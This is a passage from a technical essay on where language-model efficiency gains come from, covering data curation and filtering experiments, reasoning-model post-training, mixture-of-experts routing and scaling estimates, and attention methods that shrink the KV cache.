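Millidge suggested testing this directly by training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han published a larger experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. Each recipe covered the architecture, optimizer, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb contains pages that a classifier selected from crawls of the whole web as likely to improve a model.

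They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and measured how scores rose with compute between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. All runs used the same tokenizer and text length, and each combination had its own best ratio of parameters to tokens. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so loss can't be compared across datasets. They instead scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain at the same average score.

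| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The 15 in the last row is the joint yearly gain compounded over six years. If the separate gains were independent, they would multiply to 44. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, because giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. This shows that the gains roughly add up in benchmark points, but not that they multiply in compute. The joint figure implies that a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain only a factor of about 1.25 from the 2025 recipe, while one who already had the recipe would gain a factor of about 4 from the data.

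The overlap may partly reflect scale. With both improvements, a model needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match what the 2019 combination achieves with 10¹⁹, and some design changes may help less with so little compute. Data still contributes more, whichever improvement is added first. Averaged over the two orders, as in the Shapley method, data accounts for about 72 per cent of the doublings in efficiency. In the rough estimate for nanochat in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, data also contributes more than the learning algorithm.

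The figure for model recipes is the less reliable of the two. Patel and Han tuned the peak learning rate at a few model sizes and fitted a formula for the rest, but they did not tune other settings, such as batch size. For OLMo-2, they used settings that its developers had published for small models. They expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. GPT-NeoX beat GPT-2 at every smaller budget but fell behind it at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which may be noise in the benchmark scores.

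### Web datasets under one recipe

Comparisons between finished models rarely settle how much data matters. In the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, the two sides disagreed about what caused Gopher's tenfold advantage over Cerebras-GPT. Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain the advantage, but so could DeepMind's unpublished methods or more careful tuning.

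Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, avoided this problem by training models with a fixed recipe on different datasets. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A model with 7 billion parameters and about 140 billion training tokens scored 34.2 when trained on C4, an older web dataset, 36.9 on RefinedWeb, 38.7 on FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, and 44.1 on their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline.

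Much of that advantage came from a simple classifier that they trained to recognise good pages. It learned from instructions with answers and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. In a separate comparison, this classifier led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of classifier trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's. People's judgments of quality were of little use for choosing pages, so Li and colleagues had to find good examples by trial and error.

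Li and colleagues also trained a larger version on 2.6 trillion tokens, adding code and mathematics. It scored 63.7 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 66.2 for Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. This ratio probably overstates the value of the data, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far past the Chinchilla point, where additional text lowers the loss only slowly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are weaker at code and mathematics, which they had not focused on.

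### Gains that depend on the test

The gain from data can vary several-fold with the choice of benchmarks. In Patel and Han's experiment, the Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including patents, court opinions, computer code and research papers, most of which help little with general questions in English. The ranking might well be different on a programming test.

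*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this dependence directly. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, scores web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks and keeps the top tenth. In scaling curves fitted to more than 500 models, the method cut the compute needed for a given average score by a factor of 4.7 compared with lightly filtered text. The factor was 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns.

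Part of the advantage came from weakening other abilities. On 39 other benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the targeted data scored 44.2, while a model trained with the DCLM-Baseline filter scored 46.3. UltraFineWeb's classifier also selects pages for their effect on measured performance, so some of the 12-fold gain may reflect a closer match between the data and the tests. The saving is real for a developer who wants a model to answer such questions, but it is not a 12-fold gain in general ability.

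### Clean data and larger models

The data gain may also shrink with scale, because poor text does more harm to small models, which have little capacity to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP as the best estimate for the largest pretraining runs, about 50 million times Patel and Han's largest budget.

Mohri and colleagues compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same sample. Models with 15 million parameters did worse on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, however long they trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text after enough passes through the data. Even documents with shuffled words helped the larger models, probably because they still show which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues projected from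 experiments with larger samples that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on text selected by RefinedWeb's filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers currently use about 1/2,000 of that compute, so the result is no reason to stop filtering today.

Other experiments differ on how quickly the best filter changes with compute. In the benchmark-targeting experiments, the best filter kept the top 3 per cent of pages at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30 per cent at 10²³, but the figure for the larger budget is extrapolated. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for noise, and suggests that extrapolation explains the difference. Developers can also repeat clean text instead of adding worse text. At the largest budget in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), repeating a filtered dataset gave better results than using the larger collection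 it came from, provided that weight decay (a setting that keeps the model's weights small) was adjusted for the repetition.

Some design improvements become more valuable with scale, as the transformer did relative to the LSTM. Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs stable and reducing memory use. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't include this benefit, because small models don't have the failures that such changes prevent in very large ones. This is a good reason not to apply the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 to frontier models, but the experiment doesn't estimate the ratio at that scale.

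### Synthetic data and distillation

Filtering selects from text that people have already written. Developers also train models on synthetic data generated by other models. They also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it imitated, with 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

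The 3 per cent figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, without which the small one could not have learned with so little compute. Distillation therefore spreads existing capabilities using less compute but doesn't by itself extend the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models of a given capability to distillation from ever better frontier models. Epoch AI is less sure that distillation and synthetic data explain the estimates of rapid progress in training efficiency, because some researchers tried to exclude models trained with these methods and still found very rapid progress.

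Synthetic text can also come from rewriting existing pages. Nemotron-CC, a web dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a model rephrased. In the benchmark-targeting experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.9 per cent with Nemotron-CC and 63.3 with RefinedWeb, without further filtering of either. The difference can't be attributed to rephrasing alone, because Nemotron-CC was also deduplicated more thoroughly. The researchers also could not check Nemotron-CC for rephrased test questions.

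### The gain from reasoning models

None of these experiments covers reinforcement learning after pretraining, which has become a major source of improvement. Raschka describes language-model development in 2025 as dominated by reasoning models. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains these models to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating GPT models' scores to their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Estimates for other benchmarks and for Anthropic's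 Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably needed less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were built on.

They suggest that this gain may be larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is true if the transformer's gain was a factor of 7.2, as Ho and colleagues estimated, but not if it was several-hundred-fold, as in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

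Part of the tenfold gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it. Ho and Berg compared the two modes and found that reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for a factor of about 3. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the previous version with added reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

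The gain also varies between tasks. Reasoning models did better on average in about 90 per cent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, but the improvement was large in mathematics and close to zero in fiction writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to have answers that are easy to check, so the average gain on them is probably larger than the average gain across real work.

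Newer measurements are scarce. In a later essay, Epoch AI lists only two other estimates for post-training. One, published in 2023, found 5- to 30-fold gains from individual techniques, and the other is an informal figure of threefold a year that Anthropic gave without explanation. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to calculate a trend. The tenfold estimate therefore applies to the first reasoning models and is weak evidence of how much later ones have gained.

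Early signs suggest that reinforcement-learning post-training is a young line of research with easy improvements left. Raschka lists about a dozen changes that researchers made in 2025 to GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 model, and reports that several greatly improved his own training runs. Experiments could also be cheap. DeepSeek estimated the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000, compared with about $5 million for the model it started from.

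These gains still depend on pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best scores after post-training rise steadily with pretraining compute, whereas models without post-training often score lower than others that used less compute. Millidge also attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data. Earlier models rarely found correct answers to hard problems, so there was little to reward. Post-training therefore doesn't fit neatly under either data or algorithms.

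### Whether data work can be fished out

Data curation is also research, and it can run short of both good text and good ideas for selecting text. Mohri and colleagues cite estimates of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet. The DCLM-Baseline dataset contains 3.8 trillion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the text it was filtered from. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion training tokens under the Chinchilla rule, so developers of very large models already have to repeat clean text, accept worse text or obtain new material.

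Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same Common Crawl archive. Even a perfect filter could only find the best pages in that archive, so gains from selection have a limit, although no one knows how close it is. This is a clearer argument for a limit than anyone has made for model design, but it doesn't apply to synthetic text, expert-written examples or new practice problems for reinforcement learning.

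There is also weak evidence that general-purpose filters are becoming harder to improve. On text from the RefinedWeb pipeline, benchmark targeting gave a gain of 4.7 points over light filtering but only 1.8 over the DCLM-Baseline filter from a year earlier, so the older filter had already provided more than half of the gain. Most of the newer gain came from targeting the same benchmarks used for testing. When the filter targeted 39 other benchmarks instead, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.0 per cent on the ten standard ones, against 64.8 with the older filter. The advantage was somewhat larger on Nemotron-CC, at 66.6 against 65.9. These results come from only one new method, and better ones may exist.

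Data research sometimes takes a lot of effort. *DataComp-LM* has 59 authors and reports 416 baseline experiments, while Shazeer developed SwiGLU in a single-author paper. But the data project also produced a much larger gain, and the number of authors is a poor measure of how long they worked. Curation ideas are straightforward to test by training models on different selections of data, so AI systems that run experiments might speed this work up.

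Showing that curation is being fished out would require a record of gains and effort over several years. Patel and Han's average of 1.51 a year can't show whether progress slowed between 2019 and 2025. Their results for single years depend heavily on which dataset they chose to represent each year, and they did not measure the effort that went into making the datasets.

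## Mixture-of-experts models

Millidge counts finer-grained mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers among the minor algorithmic improvements of recent years. But estimates of how much MoE layers reduce training compute range from a factor of about 1.4 to 20 or more, partly because researchers hold different factors constant when they compare models. If the higher estimates are right, MoE is the most valuable change to the transformer's design since 2017, and much of its value came from refinements published after 2023.

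### How routing works

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward layer in a transformer block. It contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses all the parameters.

The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives a score $h_i$ for each expert. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$, and the layer adds up the outputs $E_i(x)$ of the $k$ highest-scoring experts, weighted by those probabilities:

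$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Only the two highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer's output is 0.61 times the first expert's output plus 0.22 times the second's. Some versions rescale the two weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. The router can learn through these weights because the output changes smoothly with them, even though the choice of experts is abrupt.

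Suppose the token's vector has 1,024 numbers and each expert has an inner width of 4,096. An expert's two matrices hold 8.4 million parameters, so the four experts hold 34 million. With 64 experts the layer would hold 537 million, but each token would still pass through only two experts and use 17 million parameters. Only the router's computation would grow, from 4,096 to 65,536 multiplications per token, which is less than half a per cent of the two experts' computation.

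Developers quote two sizes for an MoE model. The total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and the active parameters, those the model uses to process a single token, determine most of the compute. A larger total helps because the model can store more of what it learns, even if each token needs only a little of it.

### Keeping the experts busy

Without correction, most experts can end up idle. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues found that their router kept choosing the same few experts. Those experts then trained faster than the others, which led the router to choose them even more. To correct this, the team added random noise to the router's scores and introduced two penalties for uneven use.

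Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, reduced this to a single penalty, which they added to the training loss:

$$0.01 \times N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. With four equally used experts, $N \sum_i f_i P_i$ is 1. If every token goes to one expert and the router gives it an average probability of 0.7, the value rises to 2.8. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the probabilities of the experts that receive the most tokens.

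*Switch Transformers* limited how many tokens each expert could accept, because the hardware needed fixed sizes in advance. With 800 tokens, four experts and a 25 per cent margin, each expert accepts up to 250 tokens. If 300 tokens choose the same expert, 50 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual connection. In the paper's experiments, this typically happened to less than 1 per cent of tokens.

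A balancing penalty can conflict with the goal of predicting text. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, instead balances load mainly by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. The bias is lowered for overused experts and raised for underused ones. It affects which experts the router chooses but not the weights on their outputs.

### From 2017 to fine-grained experts

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, and Shazeer and colleagues applied them to language models a few months before the transformer appeared. They placed a layer of up to 4,096 experts between two LSTM layers. The largest version used about as many operations per word as the baseline, but its perplexity (the number of equally likely words that a given loss corresponds to) was 24 per cent lower.

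After the same number of passes through the training text, this model also beat the best published one with 6 per cent of the operations per word, a 17-fold reduction. Training GPU-hours fell only eightfold, from 1,888 to 240. The operation count excluded the output layer, and the MoE model ran less efficiently on its GPUs.

Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a router must compare at least two experts per token to learn. Fedus and colleagues sent each token to one expert and found that this worked slightly better. Their fastest model reached a target loss in 62.8 hours, compared with 68.7 for the best version using two experts per token and 131.1 for T5-Large, a dense model that uses more compute per token.

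Later developers went back to using several experts per token but made each one smaller. Until then, an expert was usually as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) adjusted expert size with a variable they called granularity. At a granularity of 8, the layer has eight times as many experts, each an eighth as large, and sends each token to eight times as many of them. The total and active parameter counts stay the same, apart from the router's parameters.

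Smaller experts allow more useful combinations. In an example from *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025), a model has to handle three topics in three languages. If each token uses one large expert, the model needs nine experts, one for each combination. It needs only six half-sized experts, three for topics and three for languages, if each token uses two.

DeepSeek made the same change at about the same time in DeepSeekMoE, and added shared experts that process every token. These were meant to hold common knowledge so that the other experts would not each have to learn it. DeepSeek-V3 kept this design, along with a compressed form of attention. Most of its layers have one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which process each token.

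Shared experts now look like a minor refinement. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Chinese company Ant Group, found that they had only a secondary effect and that one per layer is usually enough. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the shared expert's relative size made little difference.

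### The trend in sparsity

A model is sparser when a smaller share of its parameters is active. The table compares openly released transformers with the 2017 model that used 6 per cent of the operations.

| Model | Year | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, smallest budget | 2017 | 4.3 | 0.009 | 0.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 | 13 | 28% |
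| DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | 16 | 2.8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2025 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 2026 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2026 | 1,050 | 49 | 4.7% |

Among these transformers, the active share fell about fivefold between 2023 and the end of 2024, and it has stayed between 3 and 6 per cent since. Mistral, a French developer, increased total parameters by 56 per cent from Large 3 to Large 4 but active parameters by only 20 per cent. The 2017 model was already far sparser than any of its successors in the table, but it took years to make sparse models work well at a much larger scale.

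### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Dense baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | T5-Base, with equal compute per token | up to 7, in training speed |
| Fedus and colleagues | T5-Large | 2.1, in training time |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Several, from earlier papers | at most 2 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Well-balanced transformer, at 10²⁰ FLOP | 20 |
| Tian and colleagues | Transformer, at 10²² FLOP | over 7 |
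| Li and colleagues | Transformer with equal total parameters | about 1.4 |

Gundlach and colleagues took their figure from five papers, one of them on image models. They gave less weight to a paper that reported larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute. Their study covers progress only up to 2023, so it leaves out later work on fine-grained experts.

One of the five papers, by Li and colleagues, answers a different question. It compares MoE and dense models with the same total parameters as well as the same training compute. This removes the main advantage of MoE, which is that a developer can add parameters with almost no extra compute.

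Even under this restriction, MoE models outperformed dense ones. With 2 billion total parameters, 20 per cent of them active, the MoE model closed 57 per cent of the gap between a dense model with the same compute and one with 1.8 times as much, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. With 7 billion parameters, the MoE model did better on most benchmarks than a dense model trained with 1.9 times as much compute. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues also found that MoE can be worthwhile when memory is limited.

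For developers who can afford the memory, the estimate of Tian and colleagues is more informative. They trained over 300 models, chose training settings separately for each compute budget, and fitted a formula for the gain over a dense model:

$$\text{gain} = (A+0.0163)^{\,1.23\,-\,0.0761\log_{10}C\,-\,0.117\log_2 G\,+\,0.0167(\log_2 G)^2}$$

$A$ is the share of experts that each token uses, $C$ the training compute and $G$ the granularity, here defined as twice the length of the token's vector divided by the expert's inner width. At a granularity of 12, near the best value, it gives these gains:

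| Share of experts active | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 6.25% | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 3.1% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 1.6% | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.8% | 6.4 | 11 |

The formula was fitted to runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so Tian and colleagues tested it with a larger pair of models. After both had trained on 1 trillion tokens, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters came within 0.01 of the loss of a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model. The MoE model averaged 45.5 across their benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0. On individual tests, the MoE model ranged from 12 points worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, to 16 points better on a programming test.

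This supports a gain of about 7, though the comparison includes only one model of each kind. Both models were trained far past the Chinchilla point, so the result does not show how much MoE saves when each design has its best balance of parameters and training text.

The formula may also explain why older estimates were near 2. A traditional full-sized expert has an inner width four times the length of the token's vector, which is a granularity of 0.5 on this scale. At that granularity, with 3.1 per cent of experts active at 10²² FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 2.6. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only granularities from 2 to 16, but it is consistent with the older estimates reflecting an older design.

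The 20-fold estimate is harder to accept. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, which may have put some models at a disadvantage. Tian and colleagues give this as one reason for the difference. They also cite the earlier study's sparser design, in which only one expert in 64 was active at the ordinary expert size.

### Whether the gain grows with scale

Both scaling studies found that MoE's advantage grows with compute, but slowly. In the formula from Tian and colleagues, the gain grows by about 26 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues projected that the gain would rise from 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP to over 40-fold beyond 10²⁵, or about 15 per cent for every tenfold increase. By comparison, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase.

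If a developer's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, even the faster of the two MoE rates raises the gain by only about 15 per cent a year. Researchers have reported much faster efficiency trends for language models as a whole.

An influential 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, predicting that dense models would overtake MoE models above a certain size. But they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and MoE models need more text than dense ones to perform their best. As models grew, the fixed amount of text became increasingly inadequate. Both later studies give this explanation, and both found that the advantage of MoE models grew when they increased the text along with the compute.

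The evidence at frontier scale is thin. The largest models of Krajewski and colleagues had 3.7 billion total parameters, or about 86 million active ones by the paper's method of counting. They trained on at most 130 billion tokens, so no run could have used much more than 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 40-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation to five orders of magnitude more compute than the experiments used. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants of a scaling law, not its exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would stay roughly the same at any scale.

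### Memory, communication and stability

All these estimates of training FLOP gains leave out the main drawbacks of MoE. DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, while a dense model with the same number of active parameters would need 37. The whole model has to stay in memory because the next token may use any of its experts.

Large models spread their experts over many chips, so token vectors have to travel between chips. In the experiments of Fedus and colleagues, an MoE model processed 1,000 examples a second, while a dense model with the same number of operations per token processed 1,600. Smaller experts make this problem worse because, as Shazeer and colleagues calculated, the computation an expert does for each number sent over the network is proportional to its inner width. In the layer with an inner width of 4,096, dividing every expert into eight would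 cut that computation to an eighth.

The router can also require a lot of computation. In one small model, a granularity of 8 gave the best result for a given training time. At 16, the extra computation for routing outweighed the benefit.

MoE models are also harder to train reliably. When Fedus and colleagues used a fast 16-bit number format throughout, training failed. A 32-bit format worked but was 17 per cent slower. Using 32 bits only inside the router kept training stable at nearly full speed.

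The need for more text can also be a drawback. At equal compute and total parameters, the best 2-billion-parameter MoE model of Li and colleagues used 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense one. When they repeated text to avoid needing more, their 7-billion-parameter MoE model still had a lower loss than the dense baseline, but its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 32.9 to 24.6 per cent, about the level of random guessing.

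### Old idea, new refinements

Much of the progress in MoE since 2017 came from activating an even smaller share of the experts, which required better engineering more than a new principle. By the Ant Group formula, reducing that share from 25 to 3.1 per cent triples the gain at 10²² FLOP. Granularity, the division of experts into smaller ones, was a separate discovery. Increasing it from 2 to 12 improves the gain by a factor of about 1.4, and the improvement over full-sized experts may be nearly threefold.

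The history of expert granularity is evidence against the view that researchers found nearly all the good changes to the transformer within a few years. Splitting experts into smaller ones is simple, but most developers kept the original size for about seven years. As with the Kaplan scaling rule, a large gain remained available because few people questioned a default.

The remaining gains from both changes are probably smaller. In the formula, halving the active share from 25 to 12.5 per cent raises the gain by 51 per cent at 10²² FLOP, but halving it from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent raises it by only 20 per cent. Even with unlimited experts, the gain at that budget could not exceed about 14.

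Increasing granularity, which means splitting experts into smaller ones, also has diminishing returns. Krajewski and colleagues' fit implies that raising it from 1 to 16 is worth about as much as doubling the model's parameters, while any further increase is worth at most another 20 per cent. Tian and colleagues found that very small experts made models worse, but the best size depended on how evenly the router spread the tokens, so better routing could make smaller experts useful again.

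Measuring these effects has become a large undertaking. Li and colleagues trained about 250 models on a combined 50 trillion tokens. These studies mostly measure and tune existing designs, so their size does not show how much effort a new idea would take. Many combinations of design choices also remain untested. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) covers five design variables and compares five earlier scaling laws, none of which includes more than three of those variables. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), most studies also keep attention and the dense layers fixed while they vary the experts, so they could miss gains from changing these parts together.

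## Attention and inference efficiency

Mixture-of-experts layers reduce the compute a model needs for each token but increase the memory it occupies. The main changes to attention since 2019 have instead reduced the memory and time needed for inference (running the model after training). They have made processing long texts far more efficient, but they save little or no training compute, so they barely register as compute-equivalent gains. Whether transformer design looks fished out therefore depends partly on whether more efficient inference counts as progress.

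### The KV cache

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each new token it compares a query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each of these parallel copies is called a head. In the original transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The memory needed for each token is

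$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 covers keys and values. With 80 layers, 64 heads of 128 numbers and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, this gives 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB per token. A text of 131,072 tokens, the length of a long novel, needs 344 GB. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory.

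The chip also has to read the whole cache again for every new token. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Ordinary attention over a 16-bit cache does only about one operation per byte, so the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for data. When the chip serves many users at once, it can read the model's weights once and use them for everyone, but it has to read a separate cache for each conversation.

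### Sharing keys and values

The simplest remedy is to share keys and values between heads. In multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in 2019, each head has its own queries, but all heads in a layer use one set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache in the example above 64-fold, to 41 KB per token, but tends to make models slightly worse. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each small group of heads shares one set. With 8 key-value heads for 64 query heads, the cache is an eighth of its original size, or 43 GB for 131,072 tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions.

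Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, compared the three designs using T5, an older Google model, on summarization, translation and question answering.

| Model | Attention | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | Multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5-XXL | Multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL | Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-XXL | Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |

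"GQA: Training Generalized Multi-Query Transformer Models from Multi-Head Checkpoints" converted an existing T5-XXL model instead of training new versions from scratch. It averaged the key and value matrices of the heads in each group, then continued pretraining for another 5 per cent of the original steps. Judged by training compute, this is a small step backwards, since it takes 5 per cent more to reach a slightly lower score, but the model generates answers 5.4 times as fast.

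The experiment doesn't show how a grouped-query model trained from scratch would compare. Ainslie and colleagues did train several T5-Large models from scratch with multi-query attention, but the loss spiked frequently, and fine-tuning on long texts failed immediately.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache further while giving every head its own keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, each layer compresses a token's vector $x$ into a much shorter vector $c$ and stores only that. The keys and values of head $i$ are then matrix multiples of $c$:

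$$c = W x, \qquad k_i = U_i\,c, \qquad v_i = V_i\,c$$

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 61 layers, each with 128 heads of 128 numbers. For each token, a layer stores the compressed vector, which has 512 numbers, and a separate 64-number key that carries the token's position and is shared by all heads, for a total of 576 numbers. Ordinary attention with the same heads would store 32,768, or 57 times as many. At 16 bits per number, the whole model stores 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also reports 70 KB, compared with 328 KB for Qwen2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention.

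The model can use the keys without rebuilding them. The match between a query and a key is $q \cdot (U_i c)$, which equals $(U_i^{\top} q) \cdot c$, so the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. Rotary embeddings would prevent this by inserting a different rotation for every earlier token, so position has its own small key.

With this shortcut, each earlier token takes about four times as many operations as in ordinary attention with the same heads, but the chip reads 57 times less data. The result is roughly 240 operations per byte, close to the 295 an H100 can perform. Latent attention therefore uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, and counting only operations would make DeepSeek's generation look less efficient.

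DeepSeek describes the quality of latent attention as comparable to that of ordinary attention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly reports that multi-query attention made long texts practical but somewhat reduced quality, and that grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the loss.

### FlashAttention

The cache is mainly a problem during generation. During training and when reading a prompt, a model processes many tokens at once, and the difficulty is the table of match scores between all pairs of tokens. For 8,192 tokens, this table has 67 million entries per head, or 134 MB at 16 bits. A straightforward program writes the table to the chip's main memory, reads it back to turn scores into weights, and reads it again to mix the values.

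FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never stores the table. For a single query with match scores $s_j$, the output of attention is

$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The chip can add up both sums in blocks, using its small, fast on-chip memory, and discard each block's scores once it has updated the totals. It also tracks the largest score so far to prevent the exponentials from overflowing. The answer is the same apart from rounding.

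*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a threefold speed-up for certain training setups and less for others, although one reader thought the factor of 3 applied to attention alone. If that reader is right and attention takes half of the training time, the whole run would be only 1.5 times as fast.

### Sparse and linear attention

With all of these methods, attention still takes more computation as the text gets longer. Sparse attention limits this growth by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. In *DeepSeek-V4*, some layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, score the merged entries with an "indexer" that takes little compute, and attend only to the best matches. Other layers compress more heavily but attend to every compressed entry. Layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, so nearby text stays available in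 full detail.

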